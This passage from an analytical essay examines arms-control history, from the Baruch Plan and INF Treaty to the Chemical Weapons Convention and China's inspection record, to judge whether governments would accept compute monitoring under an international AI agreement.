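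Most of Guest's data also begins only with formal talks or a first written proposal, and he lists the missing earlier period as a limitation. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, is in his second class. Formal talks on it took about six years, but Moscow took 41 years to let American inspectors into its missile bases if we count from the American proposal of 1946.

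More recent work also starts from the successes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites the US-Soviet limits on strategic arms, the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Paris climate agreement as evidence that rivals can agree, while acknowledging that arms control is rare. The ozone and climate agreements rely mostly on countries reporting their own figures, which is far less intrusive than letting a rival into a military site. Gan then uses a mathematical model to work out when a pause in AI development could hold. The model counts the resources that monitoring requires but, as Gan states, leaves out the security risk of being watched. That risk is a large part of why the Soviet Union kept inspectors out for so long.

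### What the closest studies of history found

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers three families of agreements: the NPT and similar regional treaties, the weapons limits the United States agreed with the Soviet Union and then Russia, and the bans on nuclear tests. The strongest monitoring system in each family has had no known major failure. Weaker systems did fail, as when Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities while the IAEA was inspecting only declared sites. Iraq's programme operated in buildings next to inspected ones, and its discovery in 1991 led states to give the agency much stronger powers. Those powers have had few real tests, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while they applied to it.

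Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying limits on large training runs would be ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. Some of the evidence is impressive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under New START, the last US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors stood next to opened missiles and counted the warheads, which had soft covers to hide their design. Telling a rival where a data centre is seems a small concession by comparison.

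The study's weak point is its definition of "manageable". Baker calls a difficulty manageable if governments adopted at least one nuclear monitoring system that faced an equal or greater difficulty, and the system worked. One success is enough, even if the same difficulty caused many other negotiations to fail. So the study shows that fears about secrecy don't always prevent agreement, but not how often they do.

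Baker also acknowledges that the study considers only verification, not other reasons talks might fail, and that detailed public sources on the negotiations were scarce. Baker adds that governments will probably tolerate less monitoring for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they have tended to treat AI security as a lower priority. The optimistic conclusion depends on developing private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and on setting up a small monitoring system that governments can expand later.

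The advice to start small has the best historical support. IAEA inspections began with research reactors, spread to all of a country's declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s and reached undeclared ones only in the 1990s. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also expects progress to come in small steps, and notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build. That history casts doubt on hopes of going from no monitoring to inspectors in four years.

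*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) adds useful balance by studying a failure, the plan that American financier Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Zaidi and Dafoe find that extreme ideas can become official policy after a shock like Hiroshima, but that much of the support for the plan was shallow. Baruch and his team wanted a deal only if the United States didn't have to make substantial compromises.

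Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and opposed to foreign inspectors. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. They doubt that better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan.

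The order of the steps made things worse, because the plan began with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources and let the United States keep its bombs until the end. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that Moscow's only two sources of leverage were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan required it to give up both immediately. A treaty that began by counting China's domestic chips while American export controls stayed in place would put Beijing in a similar position.

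ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* draws a gentler lesson from the same failure. It says countries resist giving up sovereignty even when that would be good for humanity, and that what they give up in arms control is "largely symbolic". The second claim is hard to reconcile with Zaidi and Dafoe's history, in which inspectors could have revealed the locations of Soviet nuclear facilities before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and so helped the United States attack them.

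Zaidi and Dafoe warn that they studied a single case and had relatively few histories of the Soviet side to draw on. They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons, including that private companies do most of the work. Extra nuclear weapons add less value once a country can retaliate after any attack, but AI has no obvious point like that, so governments may find it harder to decide that they have enough. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* had already offered the same failure as guidance for the second round of US-Soviet strategic arms talks in the 1970s, which ended in a treaty that the Senate never ratified.

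Wasil and colleagues compare five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which countries coordinate their export controls. For each one they describe the purpose, the powers, who makes decisions and a case of suspected cheating or non-cooperation. These cases show what can go wrong after states sign. But because all five arrangements exist, the comparison can't show how often states refuse to sign. Wasil and colleagues also don't examine how long states took to accept inspectors, and their paper has no section on its limitations.

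The paper suggests that governments will probably allow transparency in proportion to how dangerous they think the technology is. Its own cases don't fit this very well. Few people think smallpox is less frightening than nerve gas, yet the chemical weapons treaty allows inspections at 12 hours' notice, while the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors.

The paper also gives two explanations for why the United States rejected biological inspections in 2001: inspectors would have exposed companies' secrets, and they wouldn't have caught serious cheats. Both may be true, but they call for different remedies in AI monitoring. A more discreet monitoring device would help protect secrets, while catching more cheats might require inspectors to see more.

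Some precedents are also weak because they don't involve a foreign state. To support the use of whistleblowers, Wasil and colleagues' paper on verification methods cites an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which awarded $83 million to three people in one case. A government that pays citizens to report on a bank hasn't agreed to let them report on the government to a rival. The Soviet germ weapons programme is a closer match and much less encouraging. It started in 1973 and employed more than 50,000 people, but no defector exposed it until 1989.

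### Did the Cuban Missile Crisis open the door to inspectors?

The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is the usual example of a scare that led to arms control. By August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests, so McGuire is right that the first agreements came quickly. But neither agreement allowed inspections in either country.

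The two governments did discuss inspectors but failed to agree. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three visits a year to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground tests. The Americans wanted eight to ten, and later seven. In the end the two sides narrowed the treaty to what they could check without entering each other's territory. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to identify from a distance.

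Moscow had already made an offer similar to Khrushchev's in 1960, before the crisis, so the crisis may not explain his. Baker says test bans still rely mainly on distant sensors. A US-Soviet treaty with on-site inspections of nuclear explosions didn't take effect until 1990, and it covered only explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.

The precedent suggests that a scare can quickly produce communication channels and limits that outsiders can check. The response to the AI incidents of summer 2026, a reporting channel without inspections, closely resembles the Cold War hotline. The R Street Institute values that hotline as a way to talk in a crisis without limiting anyone's weapons.

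### Did parity help?

The usual precedent for a deal between near-equals is SALT I, the pair of 1972 US-Soviet agreements that capped long-range missiles and missile defences. Talks began in 1969, when the Soviet Union was catching up with the American arsenal. Zaidi and Dafoe also think a balanced bargain might have been easier in 1946 if the two countries had been roughly equal in nuclear and conventional power, although they consider that a very distant possibility.

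Parity may well have helped the two governments agree on a limit, but it did not lead to inspections. According to Baker, the Soviets rejected proposals for inspections because they feared espionage, so each side relied on satellites and other national technical means. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty drafted at MIRI, borrows this promise, which would help with finding large data centres but not with checking what the chips inside are doing.

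Parity in the 1970s was not enough to make states accept inspectors at missile bases. Inspectors came 15 years after SALT I, under a new Soviet leader. The parity was also only rough. The agreement on offensive missiles allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, which the United States accepted partly because it led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads.

Hatz describes a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty mostly required those other countries to accept inspectors, so it is a better precedent for the United States and China jointly monitoring everyone else than for monitoring each other.

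For AI, parity could even make monitoring harder to agree on. In Gan's model, a country six months behind a paused leader could catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader, compared with 12 months in the main example. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The model relies on assumed payoffs, but its result is consistent with the simpler argument that a close race needs stricter checks.

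### What changed by 1987?

The INF Treaty is the strongest of the popular precedents, because it put inspectors on both sides. They visited declared missile sites, measured and counted what they found, and stayed permanently outside a few factories. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off, with little disruption to the base. The paper says AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour before it happens. That is a fair objection to agreements on how AI behaves, but it matters less for a cap on computing power.

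The treaty shows that a government can change its mind after decades of refusal, and better technology was only part of the reason. Anyone who predicted Moscow's position from its record in 1980 would have been badly wrong by 1987, so similar judgements about Beijing should be made with care.

American negotiators had called for short-notice inspections of almost any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union began to accept the idea in 1987, the United States scaled back its proposal because American agencies and companies didn't want Soviet inspectors at their sites. A country's demand for inspections is therefore weak evidence that it would accept them at home, and the same caution should apply to American calls for a verifiable AI deal.

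Countries that agree to monitoring can also suspend it later. START I, signed in 1991, let either side suspend almost all of the treaty's monitoring in a crisis while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them. Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in August 2022, and President Putin later cited Western support for Ukraine as the main reason for suspending the treaty. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the treaty's limits on weapons, but neither could send inspectors to check. A dispute unrelated to AI could stop inspections under an AI agreement in the same way.

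### The treaty Japan walked out of

The R Street Institute argues against signing an AI agreement, and its main historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleship tonnage of five powers. The treaty seemed to work for about a decade. Japan then withdrew, and R Street says the other powers had spent years planning their navies around limits Japan no longer recognised. R Street attributes both this failure and secret cheating on the biological weapons treaty to the difficulty of verification and to how little countries lose by breaking an agreement.

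Poor verification doesn't seem to explain the collapse of the Washington Naval Treaty. Japan announced in December 1934 that it would leave, so no inspections were needed to detect its withdrawal, and the limits bound it until the end of 1936. It's also doubtful that the treaty was still holding back the US Navy by then. Congress had been slow to pay for ships, and it didn't authorise building up to the limits the treaties already allowed until 1934.

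Verification did matter elsewhere in the naval system. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check. Countries could therefore cheat even on tonnage, which R Street gives as an example of something easy to measure. This supports the case for better monitoring as much as the case against treaties.

The episode still supports a narrower worry that if a country quits an AI agreement, the others will need time to respond and could get far less than two years' notice. This is a reason to keep an agreement flexible and watch for early signs of withdrawal. Because none of the five navies had to admit inspectors, the episode isn't evidence about whether the United States or China would.

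### What inspections has China accepted?

China has accepted more foreign inspection than its reputation suggests, but very little at the sites most important to its military competition with the United States.

| Arrangement | What China has accepted | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA agreement, signed in 1988 | Inspections at civilian nuclear plants that China offers | The weapons programme |
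| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1996 | Monitoring stations on Chinese soil | On-site inspections, since the treaty isn't in force and China hasn't ratified it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, ratified in 1997 | Routine inspections of declared chemical plants and former weapons facilities | Nothing in principle, but no country has used the right to demand a surprise inspection |
| Border agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states, 1997 | Mutual inspections of troops and weapons within 100 kilometres of the border | Strategic nuclear forces and everything further inland |

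The IAEA row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inspections of civilian plants in countries with nuclear weapons were mainly a gesture of fairness. Baker explains that these countries volunteered for inspections to help reassure other countries, which were afraid that being inspected would put their own nuclear industries at a disadvantage.

The border agreement is a better counterexample to the claim that China never lets foreigners look at its armed forces, because it allowed Russian and Chinese officers to check each other's units. But it followed years of improving relations after the two countries had nearly gone to war in 1969. That fits the view, common among Chinese experts, that trust has to come before cooperation, and the United States and China have nothing like that trust now.

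The chemical treaty is the most useful example because the United States and China both joined it and let international inspectors visit private companies. Like data centres, chemical plants can serve civilian or military purposes. Baker and colleagues note that no state has ever requested one of the treaty's "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites, which can include undeclared ones. Both governments have therefore accepted regular inspections of sites they declared, but nobody knows how either would respond to an inspection of a site chosen by a rival.

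China also took much longer to join the NPT than the chemical treaty. The NPT opened for signature in 1968, but Beijing denounced it as a tool of the superpowers and stayed out until 1992, although the treaty would have recognised China's right to have nuclear weapons. China signed the chemical treaty as soon as it opened in 1993 and ratified it four years later. Unlike the NPT, the chemical treaty has the same rules for everyone, which fits the idea that Beijing cares a great deal about reciprocity. But China's attitude to treaties had also changed by the 1990s, so these two cases can't show whether reciprocity made the difference.

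### Four questions to ask about a precedent

Hatz argues that nuclear comparisons can be useful even when AI is very different. They provide concepts, warn against past mistakes and make ambitious proposals thinkable. All of that is reasonable, but none of it produces a probability. Before a precedent changes anyone's estimate of whether a government would accept compute monitoring, it should have good answers to four questions:

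1. Did the author count the failures? A scare that led to a treaty should appear alongside the scares that didn't, such as the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969.
2. Was it the same level of monitoring? A treaty that states checked by satellite isn't evidence that they would admit inspectors.
3. Were the same states involved? Moscow's change of mind in 1987 is only indirect evidence about Beijing.
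4. How long did consent take, counting from the first request and not from the start of the talks that finally succeeded?

No single precedent passes the first question, because one case isn't enough to calculate a success rate. The other three questions distinguish between the cases quite well.

| Precedent | Most intrusive monitoring accepted | United States and China both taking part? | Time to consent |
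|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban of 1963 | Observation from outside | No | No inspectors agreed |
| SALT I, 1972 | Observation from outside | No | No inspectors agreed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Permanent inspectors at a few factories | No | 41 years from the Baruch Plan |
| China's border agreement, 1997 | Visiting inspectors | China only | About seven years of talks |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, opened in 1993 | Visiting inspectors | Yes | About 12 years of talks |

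The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent, although writers on AI usually cite nuclear examples first. It involved the United States, China and Russia, covered private industry and used inspectors. Its main weakness as a precedent is that by the early 1990s neither the United States nor China considered chemical weapons important to its security, so both gave up little by agreeing to a ban, whereas both consider advanced AI important to their security.
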